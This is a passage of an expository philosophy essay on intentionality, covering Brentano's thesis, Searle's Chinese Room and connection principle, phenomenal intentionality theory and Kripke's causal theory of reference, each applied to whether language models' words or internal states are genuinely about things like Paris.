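# Intrinsic and Derived Intentionality: What Makes a Thought, a Word or an AI System's State About Something

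## What it means for a thought to be about Paris

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Beliefs, hopes, memories, sentences, maps and films have it, but most things don't. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a book about Paris, which has this property although the city itself does not. Philosophers disagree over where the property comes from. A thought about Paris might have it by its own nature, or only because of the thought's causal history, its biological function or the way others interpret the thinker. A few philosophers hold that nothing has it at all. The dispute used to concern people, animals and books, but it now also concerns language models, which can write fluent paragraphs about Paris without having been to Paris or anywhere else.

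The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching towards something, and has little to do with intending to act. An intention to visit Paris is about Paris, but so are the belief that Paris is crowded and regret at having left. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) points out that intentions are one example of intentionality among many, with no special status.

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the particular thing it picks out, as "Paris" picks out the city. Content is what a state or sentence represents as being the case, and so what would make it true or false. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, is true if water is liquid at room temperature and false otherwise.

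Two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in content. "Paris" and "the capital of France" pick out one city, but "Paris is on the Seine" and "the capital of France is on the Seine" differ in content, because only the second would become false if the French government moved to Marseille. Speaks adapts another example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, yet calling a sheep a creature with a heart is not calling it a creature with kidneys. On the usual view, content fixes reference, so two expressions with the same content must pick out the same thing. Speaks warns that philosophers do not have even rough agreement beyond this point.

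### Why aboutness is puzzling

Ordinary relations hold only between things that exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar. But it seems that a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and Kant believed that phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, caused combustion. Such beliefs can't all be about the same nothing, since a child who believes in Santa Claus and a Greek who believed in Poseidon are in different states of mind.

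A belief in Poseidon is not about the believer's idea of Poseidon, even though the idea exists and the god does not. Dennett and Haugeland give two reasons. Anyone, including an atheist, can believe that there is an idea of Poseidon, so believing in the idea is not the same as believing in the god. And a man who wants a two-ton diamond does not want his idea of one, because he already has that idea. Beliefs about real things are not about ideas in the believer's head either. When someone believes that London is crowded, the belief is about the city itself.

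Aboutness also depends on how its object is described. If a woman is sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler whether she knows it or not. But although Cicero and Tully were the same man, Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, perhaps because he has never heard the name "Tully" or thinks it belongs to someone else. Philosophers call a context like "Tom believes that ..." opaque because swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make a true sentence false. Similarly, a reader of Caesar can believe that Lutetia burned in 52 BC without realizing that Lutetia was Paris.

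In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm tried to turn these oddities into a test. Roughly, a sentence reports something with aboutness if replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true, if it can be true when the thing named does not exist, and if it can be true when the clause after "that" is false. Knowledge is about things but fails the last condition, because nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did. Seeing fails the first. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary's pen name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also notes that statements about laws of nature are opaque, though the laws are not about anything in the relevant sense. Opacity is therefore often a good sign of aboutness, but it does not define it.

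Another puzzle arises even when the object exists, the name is familiar and the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ava, who has never seen the French politician Lionel Jospin but believes that he is a Socialist. Her belief is a state of Ava, located where she is, yet being about Jospin is part of what makes it that belief. How can a state inside one person consist partly in a relation to someone far away whom she has never met? Most positions in the dispute are attempts to say what that relation is.

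### Brentano's thesis

Modern discussion starts from Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) proposed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. An obvious counterexample to the first claim is a throbbing pain, which does not seem to be about anything. Words, maps and fuel gauges are obvious counterexamples to the second, since they are about things but are not mental.

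Defenders of Brentano can reply that people feel pains in a particular place, so perhaps a pain in the knee is about the knee, or about damage to it. Their reply about words matters more here. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is a row of ink marks that is about Napoleon because people who know of him use it to communicate about him. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that the sentence has it only because other things with aboutness made, use or interpret the sentence. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing does not get from the aboutness of anything else. Brentano's defenders can then make the weaker claim that only minds have original intentionality, but someone has to explain how words get their meaning from thoughts. The best-known attempt, by Paul Grice, explains the meaning of words in terms of speakers' intentions to produce beliefs in their hearers. Speaks reports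 the standing objection that people also use language when they are thinking alone and have no hearer to influence.

The thesis seemed to set minds apart from matter because physical things such as rocks and electric currents are not about anything. If no physical thing can be about anything, and thoughts are about things, then thoughts are not physical. Chisholm put the argument in terms of language, claiming that reports of what people believe cannot be translated into reports of how they behave. Quine agreed, and concluded that we must either accept an independent science of the mental and give up the view that everything is physical, or keep that view and treat talk of beliefs as baseless.

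Few philosophers have been happy with either option. More have looked for something physical that aboutness might turn out to be. "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else," Jerry Fodor wrote, in a passage that Speaks quotes as the standard view. Some physical devices come encouragingly close to having aboutness. A compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even though polar bears live around the Pole, so a mindless device already has a little of belief's sensitivity to how things are described.

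This story about Brentano is partly his readers' creation. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that in 1874 "intentional inexistence" meant existence *in* the mental act and had nothing to do with objects that fail to exist. At the time, Brentano thought that science studies only appearances, so every object of thought, including Paris, was an appearance within the mind. The puzzle about Poseidon could not arise for him until he accepted that thoughts reach real things. It arises in the appendix he added in 1911, where he could say only that thinking is "quasi-relational". Crane adds that Brentano was not concerned with physicalism in the twentieth-century sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy does conclude from the 1874 thesis that physical science cannot absorb psychology, but this is a claim about the two sciences and their subject matters, and it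 falls well short of proving that the mind is not the brain.

### Three questions in one phrase

Much of the later argument concerns "intrinsic intentionality", and the phrase is slippery. John Searle uses it for the aboutness that he thinks conscious minds really have, as opposed to what observers read into things. Daniel Dennett, who rejects original intentionality altogether, treats "intrinsic", "objective", "real" and "original" as labels for a single property that his opponents believe in. Van Moer complains that many philosophers mix up the original and the intrinsic, and the complaint is fair. At least three different questions hide in the phrase:

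1. Duplication: would an exact duplicate of the thing, in other surroundings, share its aboutness?
2. Borrowing: does the thing have its aboutness only because of the aboutness of something else?
3. Interpretation: is there a fact about what the thing is about, whatever any interpreter makes of it?

Only the duplication question is about what is intrinsic in the strict sense. A penny's shape is intrinsic because any perfect copy would share it, but being in someone's pocket is not, because a perfect copy could be lying in the street. Hilary Putnam imagined a man called Oscar, who lives in 1750 and drinks, bathes in and talks about water. Oscar has an exact duplicate on a distant planet, where the lakes hold a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the duplication is not quite perfect, but Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as a switch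 of aluminium and molybdenum.) Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" refers to the liquid on Earth and his twin's word to the other one. If that is right, and if it extends to their thoughts, then duplicates can differ in what they think about, and the aboutness is not intrinsic. But the difference comes from the liquid in the lakes, not from another mind that gives Oscar's thoughts their meaning, so his thoughts may still be original. Some philosophers resist Putnam's conclusion. Gabriel Segal replies that people reasoned perfectly well with the concept of phlogiston when no phlogiston existed to fix its content, so perhaps surroundings contribute less than Putnam supposed.

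A diary written in a private cipher, whose author died without sharing the key, gets all its aboutness from the author. If the author was writing about Paris, a cryptographer who decodes every entry as being about gardening is wrong, however elegant the decoding. So, assuming the author's own thoughts had definite contents, the diary's aboutness is borrowed, but no later interpreter can change it.

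A different example, also about a man called Jones, raises the interpretation question. Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. He is then moved, without his knowledge, to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only trained biologists with special equipment could tell apart from horses. He looks out and sees a schmorse. Does he now falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or truly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? His belief doesn't seem to get its meaning from anyone else, but one can still wonder whether anything settles which belief it is. In the second half of Dennett and Haugeland, where Dennett argues for his own view, he lists Searle and Fodor among those who think that something must settle it, however hard it would be to find out which belief Jones has.

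Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about Jones than about a vending machine. His example is a machine built in the United States to accept quarters and then shipped to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight and size. In Panama the machine enters the same physical state when a balboa drops in. Whether that state now "means" balboa depends, he says, on whether someone chose the machine for that job. If it arrived by mistake, its response to the first coin means nothing. Dennett goes further and counts human aboutness as derived too, but one can share his doubt about Jones without accepting that.

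If a duplicate alone in an otherwise empty universe would share a thought's aboutness, then that aboutness is not borrowed from an outside user. The reverse does not hold, since Oscar's thoughts may have unborrowed aboutness that a duplicate would not share. So proving that a language model's aboutness depends on its surroundings does not prove that the aboutness is borrowed.

### Five test cases

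The 1987 text by Dennett and Haugeland describes an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions, a distant precursor of the language model. Naive users might think they were talking to someone. The common reaction, which Dennett and Haugeland call a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", is that the system is still only a tool and that any aboutness in it is a by-product of how people use it. Whether this reaction is sound depends on exactly what the encyclopedia lacks, so it helps to compare cases that lack different things. The five cases below all have something to do with Paris.

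1. A resident of Paris, who walks its streets every day and talks about it with her neighbours.
2. A man who has read one sentence about Paris, "Paris is the capital of France", and has never met the name anywhere else.
3. A printed guidebook to Paris.
4. A language model trained only on text, much of it about Paris.
5. A language model that also receives images and acts through software tools, so that it can identify a photograph of the Pont Neuf or book a hotel near it.

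The one-sentence reader is included to complicate quick verdicts. He has had no more contact with Paris than the text-only model has, and he has read far less about it. But he has seen other cities, and he belongs to a community of speakers in a way that a guidebook does not.

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. (In symbols, it reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token.) After many such adjustments, the network gives a high probability to "Paris"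 after "The Eiffel Tower stands in". Developers usually then train it further, on sample conversations and with rewards for good answers or completed tasks, until it can converse and use tools. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes, layer by layer, between receiving text and making a prediction. Sentences about Paris and Rome produce different patterns of activations. Whether such a pattern is about the city is a separate question from whether the word "Paris" in the model's output is, and the two questions may have different answers.

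## The view that aboutness is intrinsic to conscious minds

John Searle held that a state is about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could give rise to a conscious thought. He spent much of his career trying to argue for most people's first reaction to a computerized encyclopedia, which is that it is only a tool.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks about thirst. Someone who has drunk nothing all day says that she is thirsty. If she is telling the truth, she has a conscious feeling, which has aboutness because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. A gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, meaning only that it is dry. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which, despite its name, is not a kind of intentionality. A third person explains that the French words "j'ai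 grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but only because French speakers use the words that way, so the intentionality is real but derived.

Searle uses "intrinsic" to mean only that the aboutness is neither borrowed nor merely apparent, so his division leaves open whether duplicates in different surroundings would think the same thoughts. He believes they would, but says that people can accept the division without agreeing with him about this.

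Searle argues that we must separate real intentionality from as-if intentionality because otherwise everything would have a mind. A falling stone moves as if it wanted to reach the center of the earth. Searle quotes a pharmacology article that credits the gut with a "highly developed decision making ability", and he doubts that anyone takes this to be the ability that people have. These examples refute the idea that a thing has a mind whenever we can describe it as if it had one. But an opponent can require more of the description, for example that it help predict what the thing will do. Nobody predicts a stone's fall any better by supposing that it has desires. So there must be a line between people and stones, but it takes a further argument to put that line at consciousness.

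Searle holds that the guidebook's aboutness is derived, while the Paris resident's is intrinsic. He would say that a language model's sentences have derived meaning, like the guidebook's, and that a user who says the model "knows" where to find the Louvre is speaking the way the gardener does. He published his best-known argument for treating computers this way twelve years before the book.

### The Chinese Room

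In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained general information about restaurants. Searle calls the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story "strong AI". He doesn't object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

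Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two performances look equally good. Yet he understands the English and none of the Chinese. The argument runs roughly as follows:

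1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the same program on Chinese symbols.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. If he does not understand Chinese, then running the program has not produced any understanding of Chinese.
5. So running the program is not sufficient for understanding Chinese, and since the details of the program made no difference, no other program would be sufficient either.

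Hardly anyone will dispute that Searle doesn't understand Chinese. His argument depends on inferring from this that there is no understanding at all. Critics at Berkeley rejected that inference in an objection Searle calls the systems reply. They held that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

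Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's appendix is a few inches long, for example, although the man isn't. So something inside him might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. This accurately describes what the man knows about the symbols, but the two sides disagree about whether it also describes the part that handles Chinese.

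Searle also argues that if having the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information. A critic can reply that stomachs don't answer questions about restaurants. Searle responds that the room's "answers" are answers only to the people outside. He also accuses the systems reply of begging the question. That charge is fair when the reply is offered as proof that the system understands, but the reply is stronger as a reason to doubt that the thought experiment proves the system doesn't.

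The paper also argues, without relying on the room, that programs are formal, beliefs have content, and form alone is never enough for content. Searle later developed this argument into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". Even if these premises are true, a running program is more than form, because it runs on a physical machine that has causes and effects in the world.

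Critics at Yale built on this thought in the robot reply. They said that a computer placed in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs would have real understanding. Searle first points out that they have conceded his main claim, that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just goes on matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states. Once again he moves from what the man doesn't know to what the larger thing lacks. No single cell in the Paris resident's visual system knows anything about the Seine, and nobody concludes from this that she can't see it. The man's ignorance won't persuade anyone who thinks that the robot's causal links to its surroundings are what matter.

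The argument extends easily to language models. A language model contains no list of facts about restaurants for anyone to consult, but running it consists of arithmetic that a clerk with enough paper and time could do without knowing that any of the numbers had to do with Paris. A text-only model is like the original room. A model that receives images and uses tools is closer to the robot, and Searle would deny that these additions make any difference to whether it understands.

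Searle's 1980 account of what is missing was biological. He argued that programs as such lack the causal powers by which brains produce understanding. He allowed that people might build a machine that thinks, perhaps even one with a chemistry unlike ours, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll. The paper's abstract adds that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which Searle means as a trivial claim. It is trivial if "equal" means "sufficient to produce intentionality", but then it doesn't help us find out which machines have such powers.

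### What a sleeper believes

The man in the Chinese room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness in general isn't enough for understanding. It also seems possible for a robot to be conscious without understanding language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a robot with beliefs, desires and roughly a dog's level of consciousness that doesn't necessarily understand any human language. If consciousness is the source of aboutness, it has to be the right kind of consciousness.

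Searle explicitly tied intentionality to consciousness in 1992. This raised an obvious difficulty, because at any moment people are conscious of only a tiny part of what they believe. Searle's example is a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Searle takes such reports of belief to be literally true, so he has to explain what it is about the sleeping man that makes this one true.

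Searle's answer starts from the feature of thought that lets Tom believe something of Cicero but not of Tully. People think of things under some aspects and not others, and Searle calls this aspectual shape. A man can likewise want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O. Searle argues that no facts about the man's behavior settle which he wants, since looking for water is also looking for H<sub>2</sub>O. Facts about neurons, described only as such, don't settle it either. Yet only neural activity is going on in a dreamless sleeper's brain, so the sleeper's unconscious belief seems to need an aspect that nothing present in the brain could give it.

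Searle resolves this by treating the unconscious belief as a capacity. We call a liquid in a closed bottle bleach because of what it can do, even when it isn't bleaching anything. In the same way, the sleeper's brain is in a state that can cause a conscious thought presenting Denver *as* the capital of Colorado. Brain damage or repression may block the thought, but the state has to be of a kind that could in principle cause it. Searle calls this requirement the connection principle. If he is right, some of the rules that cognitive scientists attribute to the unconscious mind are not about anything, because nobody could bring them to consciousness even in principle.

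The argument's weak point is its claim about neurons. It takes some knowledge of physics to tell from a description of moving molecules that a liquid is boiling, but the boiling is still the movement of those molecules. Searle believes that conscious thoughts are features of the brain. If brain activity can give a conscious thought its aspect, it isn't clear why other brain activity couldn't do the same for an unconscious one. Searle insists that his point is about what exists, not what we can find out, but the need to infer aspects from neurons doesn't establish a point about what exists.

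Fodor and Lepore are blunter in *What Is The Connection Principle?*. They take Searle's whole argument to be that he can think of nothing except potential consciousness that would separate original aboutness from an imitation, and they think this is weak next to the successes of cognitive science. They also press him on what "potentially conscious" means. Searle discusses people who can never become aware of a brain state that is, in everyone else, a desire for water. He counts their desire as accessible in principle because the same brain state produces awareness in others. But if a state qualifies because it could become conscious in *some* brain, unconscious rules of grammar might qualify too, and if it must be able to become conscious in the person who has it, the blocked desire would not qualify.

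### Strong, moderate and weak

Many philosophers accept that aboutness comes from consciousness without accepting Searle's argument about neurons. Their position is the phenomenal intentionality theory. "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state, such as the way a toothache or the smell of coffee is for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), which its authors revised in May 2026, distinguishes three theses about states that have aboutness:

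- **Strong:** in all of them, what it is like to be in the state constitutes the aboutness.
- **Moderate:** every state with aboutness either is of that kind or has its aboutness at least partly in virtue of states that are.
- **Weak:** some states are of that kind.

Relatively few philosophers hold the strong thesis, though David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of it. People usually mean the moderate thesis when they refer to the theory. The weak thesis commits its holders to much less. Anyone who thinks experiences are a kind of representation accepts it, including many who explain representation in terms of causes or biological functions.

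In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes the moderate view, on which aboutness begins with a certain kind of experience and other things, such as words and pictures, get theirs from that experience. He notes that the rival program has the same structure. Its followers agree with him that words and traffic signs get their aboutness from something else, but they think aboutness begins when brain states start to track conditions outside the brain.

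Terry Horgan and John Tienson defend two claims in a 2002 paper. The first is that states everyone regards as felt, such as experiences of color, have content that is inseparable from how they feel. When you see a red pen on a table with a chair behind it, you see the red as the color of a pen at some distance from you, in a room with walls and a ceiling, rather than as a bare sensation to which you then attach an object. The second is that conscious beliefs and desires, which everyone regards as being about things, have a feel that is inseparable from what they are about. For example, Horgan and Tienson think there is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

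Horgan and Tienson next consider two creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. If the first claim is true, both creatures perceive the world as being the same way. Both also have the same feeling of accepting what they see, so they have the same beliefs about what is in front of them. Horgan and Tienson argue that these beliefs, together with the feel of more abstract thoughts, determine much of what else a person believes.

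A brain in a vat makes a vivid example. It is an exact duplicate of an ordinary woman's brain, and a computer feeds it the same signals that hers receives from her body. When she thinks that she is lying on a beach with a frappé, it seems that her duplicate thinks so too, and is wrong. It could hardly be wrong if its thought had no content. Its surroundings contain no beach and no frappé, so the content appears to come from within. (Externalists, who hold that surroundings help to fix what a word refers to, will at least deny that the two brains refer to the same beach.)

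Robert Wilson objects that intuitions about envatted brains are products of theory, which opponents of the theory needn't share. In addition, the two brains in the example match in their physical organization and inputs as well as their experiences, so any of these might explain why their thoughts match. Kriegel describes a case that isolates experience better, a disembodied soul in an otherwise empty world whose inner life is exactly like ours. But people who doubt that experience is enough for aboutness may also doubt that such a soul would be thinking about anything. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the weak thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and leaves open whether aboutness has other sources.

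Charles Siewert argues from the way things look to us. If it looks to you as if there is something square in front of you, you are right or wrong depending on whether there is. Nobody has to interpret your experience first, as somebody has to interpret ink marks, so the experience already has content. Brie Gertler replies that Siewert may have the order backwards, since the content might give rise to the feel of the experience.

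Kriegel starts from the old puzzle of how we can think about Poseidon, who doesn't exist, and solves it by denying that thinking about something consists in standing in a relation to it. To think of Bigfoot is then to be in a certain condition, somewhat as dancing a waltz is moving in a certain way rather than standing in a relation to an object called a waltz. Kriegel suggests that this condition is experiential. The account explains thoughts about Bigfoot fairly well, but it makes thoughts about Paris harder to explain, because a resident's thoughts do seem to relate her to a city outside her. Other defenders of the theory, among them Adam Pautz and David Bourget, think experience is itself a relation to abstract things such as properties, so they can't use Kriegel's argument.

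An objection to rival theories supports the moderate thesis more directly. Even if a brain state reliably tracks redness, it is unclear why this should make redness available *to the person*, as something she can notice or reason about. Having an experience of red, by contrast, seems to be enough for red to be present to her. This counts against theories that appeal only to tracking. But color is the easiest case for an account based on experience, and the belief that the French president lives in Paris seems quite different from an experience of color.

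### Does thinking of Paris feel like anything?

Someone who thinks that Paris is crowded may hear the word "Paris" in her head, picture the Eiffel Tower and feel slightly weary. She could have the same sounds, images and feelings without having the thought. The question is whether, without any of them, there would still be something it is like to think that Paris is crowded. This matters because images and feelings often seem insufficient to determine what a thought is about.

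Defenders look for pairs of cases where the sensations stay the same but the understanding changes. Galen Strawson compares an English speaker and a French speaker who listen to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Horgan and Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be a complaint about making visits or about the visitors. Something seems to change when a reader switches from one meaning to the other, although the words stay the same. Alvin Goldman points to the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when the meaning seems to be present but the sound of the word is missing.

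Skeptics have a sensory explanation for each of these. Eric Lormand thinks that the tip-of-the-tongue experience consists of a felt gap, rather like hearing a silence, together with a feeling of effort. Others suspect that the two readings of the sentence about relatives come with different faint images. Mendelovici offers a case meant to rule out sensory explanations. Figures with a thousand sides and a million sides both look like circles. Imagine a woman who wrongly calls the thousand-sided one a "megagon", the correct name for the other. Her mental picture and inner word are the same as those of someone who uses the word correctly and is thinking of a million-sided figure. The case doesn't show that their experiences differ, but if they do, it is hard to see how the difference could be sensory.

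In a different test on himself, Wilson thought that George Bush was president and had images from a televised speech. After doodling and wandering around the room, he had the same thought again with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" about it. If his report is accurate, the same content can come with different experiences. Some versions of the theory allow that, since several experiences might each be sufficient for the same content. But they can't allow a difference in content with no difference in experience or in anything that depends on experience. Introspection has not settled the matter, because each side reports finding what it expected.

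Some defenders, such as Brian Loar and Bourget, accept that thinking has only a fairly thin feel of its own. They say that thoughts get much of their content from their connections to other states, ultimately to states such as perceptions. On their account, the resident's thought of Paris could draw on her experiences of its streets, while the man who has read one sentence about the city has much less to draw on.

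### Three accounts of beliefs nobody is thinking about

The sleeper's belief about the Louvre is a harder case, because no one claims that it has a feel while she is in a dreamless sleep. Kriegel says its aboutness is derived. He imagines an ideal interpreter who is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except those about derived aboutness. On his account, the sleeper's belief is about the Louvre if this interpreter would be disposed to say that it is. The belief's aboutness therefore comes from the interpreter's experience, not the sleeper's, which is odd because the interpreter may not exist.

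Pitt and Mendelovici deny that a sleeping person's beliefs have content. On their view, the sleeper has a disposition to think certain things when she wakes up, and only those later thoughts are about anything. They disagree about how much of a thought's content comes from the feel of conscious thinking. Pitt holds that this feel is rich enough to constitute what the thought is about. Mendelovici believes it is too thin to supply all the content we usually attribute to a thought. She says much of that content belongs to a derived kind of representation, which she does not count as genuine aboutness.

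One objection is that a belief can explain what someone does even when she isn't thinking about it. The resident turns left out of the Métro, deep in conversation, because she believes that the river is that way. Pitt and Mendelovici can reply that the disposition explains this, whether or not we call it contentful. Their dispute with Searle is probably partly verbal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests of this whole debate, because they agree about the disposition but disagree about whether to call it a state with aboutness.

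Dispositions to think may be the wrong dispositions to appeal to. Christopher Peacocke objects that conscious thoughts can differ from what a person believes. A man might sincerely think that he regards women as equals but consistently treat them as inferiors. It is natural to say that he has sexist beliefs, whatever he consciously thinks. Searle could add dispositions to behave, but then his account would no longer rest on consciousness alone. Kriegel can handle the case more easily, since the interpreter in his account knows how the man behaves.

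### Systems without experience, and systems nobody is sure about

Suppose that a language model has no experience. If the strong thesis is true of everything that exists, nothing inside the model is about Paris. Searle would agree, unless some state of the machine could produce a conscious thought, but he would add that the model's sentences still mean something to the people who read them. Under the moderate thesis, a pattern of activations in the model could have derived aboutness, as the sleeper's belief does, if Kriegel's interpreter were disposed to say that the pattern is about Paris. The weak thesis has no consequences for the model.

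All three theses concern only states that actually exist, so the moderate thesis is compatible with the possibility of an unconscious machine whose states have original aboutness. The thesis does apply to existing language models, but the arguments for it come almost entirely from human experience. An unconscious model with original aboutness would be a counterexample to the thesis, so the thesis can't by itself be the reason for ruling such a model out.

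If nobody knows whether a model is conscious, nobody who accepts the moderate thesis knows whether it has original aboutness. Searle's method for judging whether other creatures are conscious doesn't help much. He is sure that his dog is conscious because it behaves appropriately and has eyes, ears and skin that work much as his do. A language model can match much of human verbal behavior but has nothing like this physiology. Searle says that such similarities are good evidence of consciousness but that their absence proves nothing, and he admits that he can't prove even his table is unconscious.

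He is more definite that running the right program is never enough for consciousness. If that is right, any consciousness in a language model would have to come from the physical powers of the machine that runs it, and two machines running the same model might differ in whether they think about anything. Other defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory can consistently hold that aboutness comes from consciousness and that consciousness is a matter of how a system is organized, or of how it keeps track of its surroundings. On that view, a model with the right organization would be conscious on any hardware.

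Even a demonstration that the model was conscious would not show that its experience was about what it wrote. While producing a paragraph about the Pont Neuf, it might have an experience that had nothing to do with bridges or Paris, just as the man in the room can be bored and hungry while he hands out flawless answers about a hamburger.

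## The view that causal history fixes what a name refers to

Something has to connect a thinker with Paris in particular, and until about 1970 most philosophers thought it was a description in the thinker's mind.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell developed the description theory of names. In its simplest form, the theory is that a speaker associates a name with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits that description. If a woman thinks of Paris as the capital of France, her word "Paris" refers to whichever city is the capital of France. Later philosophers, including Searle, loosened the theory so that a name refers to whatever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer, with important beliefs counting for more. The theory explains how people can talk about Cicero although nobody alive has met him. It also explains how Tom can believe something of Cicero but not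 of Tully, even though they are the same man, since he may associate the two names with different descriptions.

### Gödel and Schmidt

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke attacked the theory at almost every point. He began with how little people know about those they name. A man in the street may say only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something. Thousands of people fit that description, but Kripke thinks the man still refers to Feynman. Others give circular descriptions. They know that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but when asked what that theory is, they say it is Einstein's.

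Kripke's most famous case concerns people who have a precise description that fits the wrong man. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt fits their description. Kripke thinks it is clear that they are talking about Gödel and that what they believe about him is false.

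Mistakes like the one in this fictional case are common. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered the axioms of arithmetic that people credit to Giuseppe Peano, and that Peano acknowledged this in a footnote. If so, people who know Peano only for the axioms have a false belief about Peano, not a true belief about Dedekind.

A defender might try a safer description, such as "the man most people credit with the proof". Kripke replies that a speaker may not have heard that most people now credit someone else. The description is also circular. People can credit Gödel with a proof only if they can already refer to him, so they can't all pick him out as the man they credit.

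P. F. Strawson suggested in a footnote that one speaker can borrow a reference from another, for example by using "Cicero" for the man Jones calls "Cicero". But people forget or misremember where they heard a name. Suppose a speaker learned "Cicero" from Smith, who was talking about the Roman orator, but thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that the speaker refers to the orator, because the name's reference depends on where he actually got it.

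Kripke has a separate argument that even an accurate description doesn't give a name's meaning. Whether "The capital of France is beautiful" is true of a situation in which Lyon had become the capital depends on Lyon, but whether "Paris is beautiful" is true of that situation still depends on Paris. Kripke calls a term that refers to the same thing across possible situations a rigid designator. He allows that a description can sometimes fix what a name refers to, as when people introduced "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, but he denies that the name then means the same as the description.

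### From the first naming to a single sentence

Kripke's alternative starts with a "baptism", in which someone names a thing, usually by pointing to it but sometimes by describing it. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes the name at this stage as a convenient label for the few people involved. Others then learn the name from them and pass it on. For the name to keep its reference, each person who learns it has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so his "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, even though he got the word from people who were talking about the emperor.

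The name "Paris" comes from the Parisii, a Gaulish people whose town the Romans called Lutetia. In late Roman times, the people's name became the town's. There was no single act of naming, but eventually people on the Seine were using a form of "Paris" for the place where they lived, which is enough to start a chain of uses. They used the name with travelers, who used it with people who had never been there. It spread into other languages, its pronunciation changed, and mapmakers and schoolteachers adopted it, each using it for the same town as their sources had. If someone first sees the name in the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and repeats the sentence, he is talking about Paris, because this chain connects his use of the name to the town.

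What the man believes about Paris hardly matters. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student called Luke who has just heard of Peano for the first time, in an article that consists of a single false sentence crediting him with the incompleteness proof. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. In the same way, if a misprint had told the one-sentence reader that Paris is the capital of Italy, he would have been wrong about Paris, not right about Rome. (Mandelkern and Linzen want to know whether a language model trained on Luke's sentence would refer to Peano too.)

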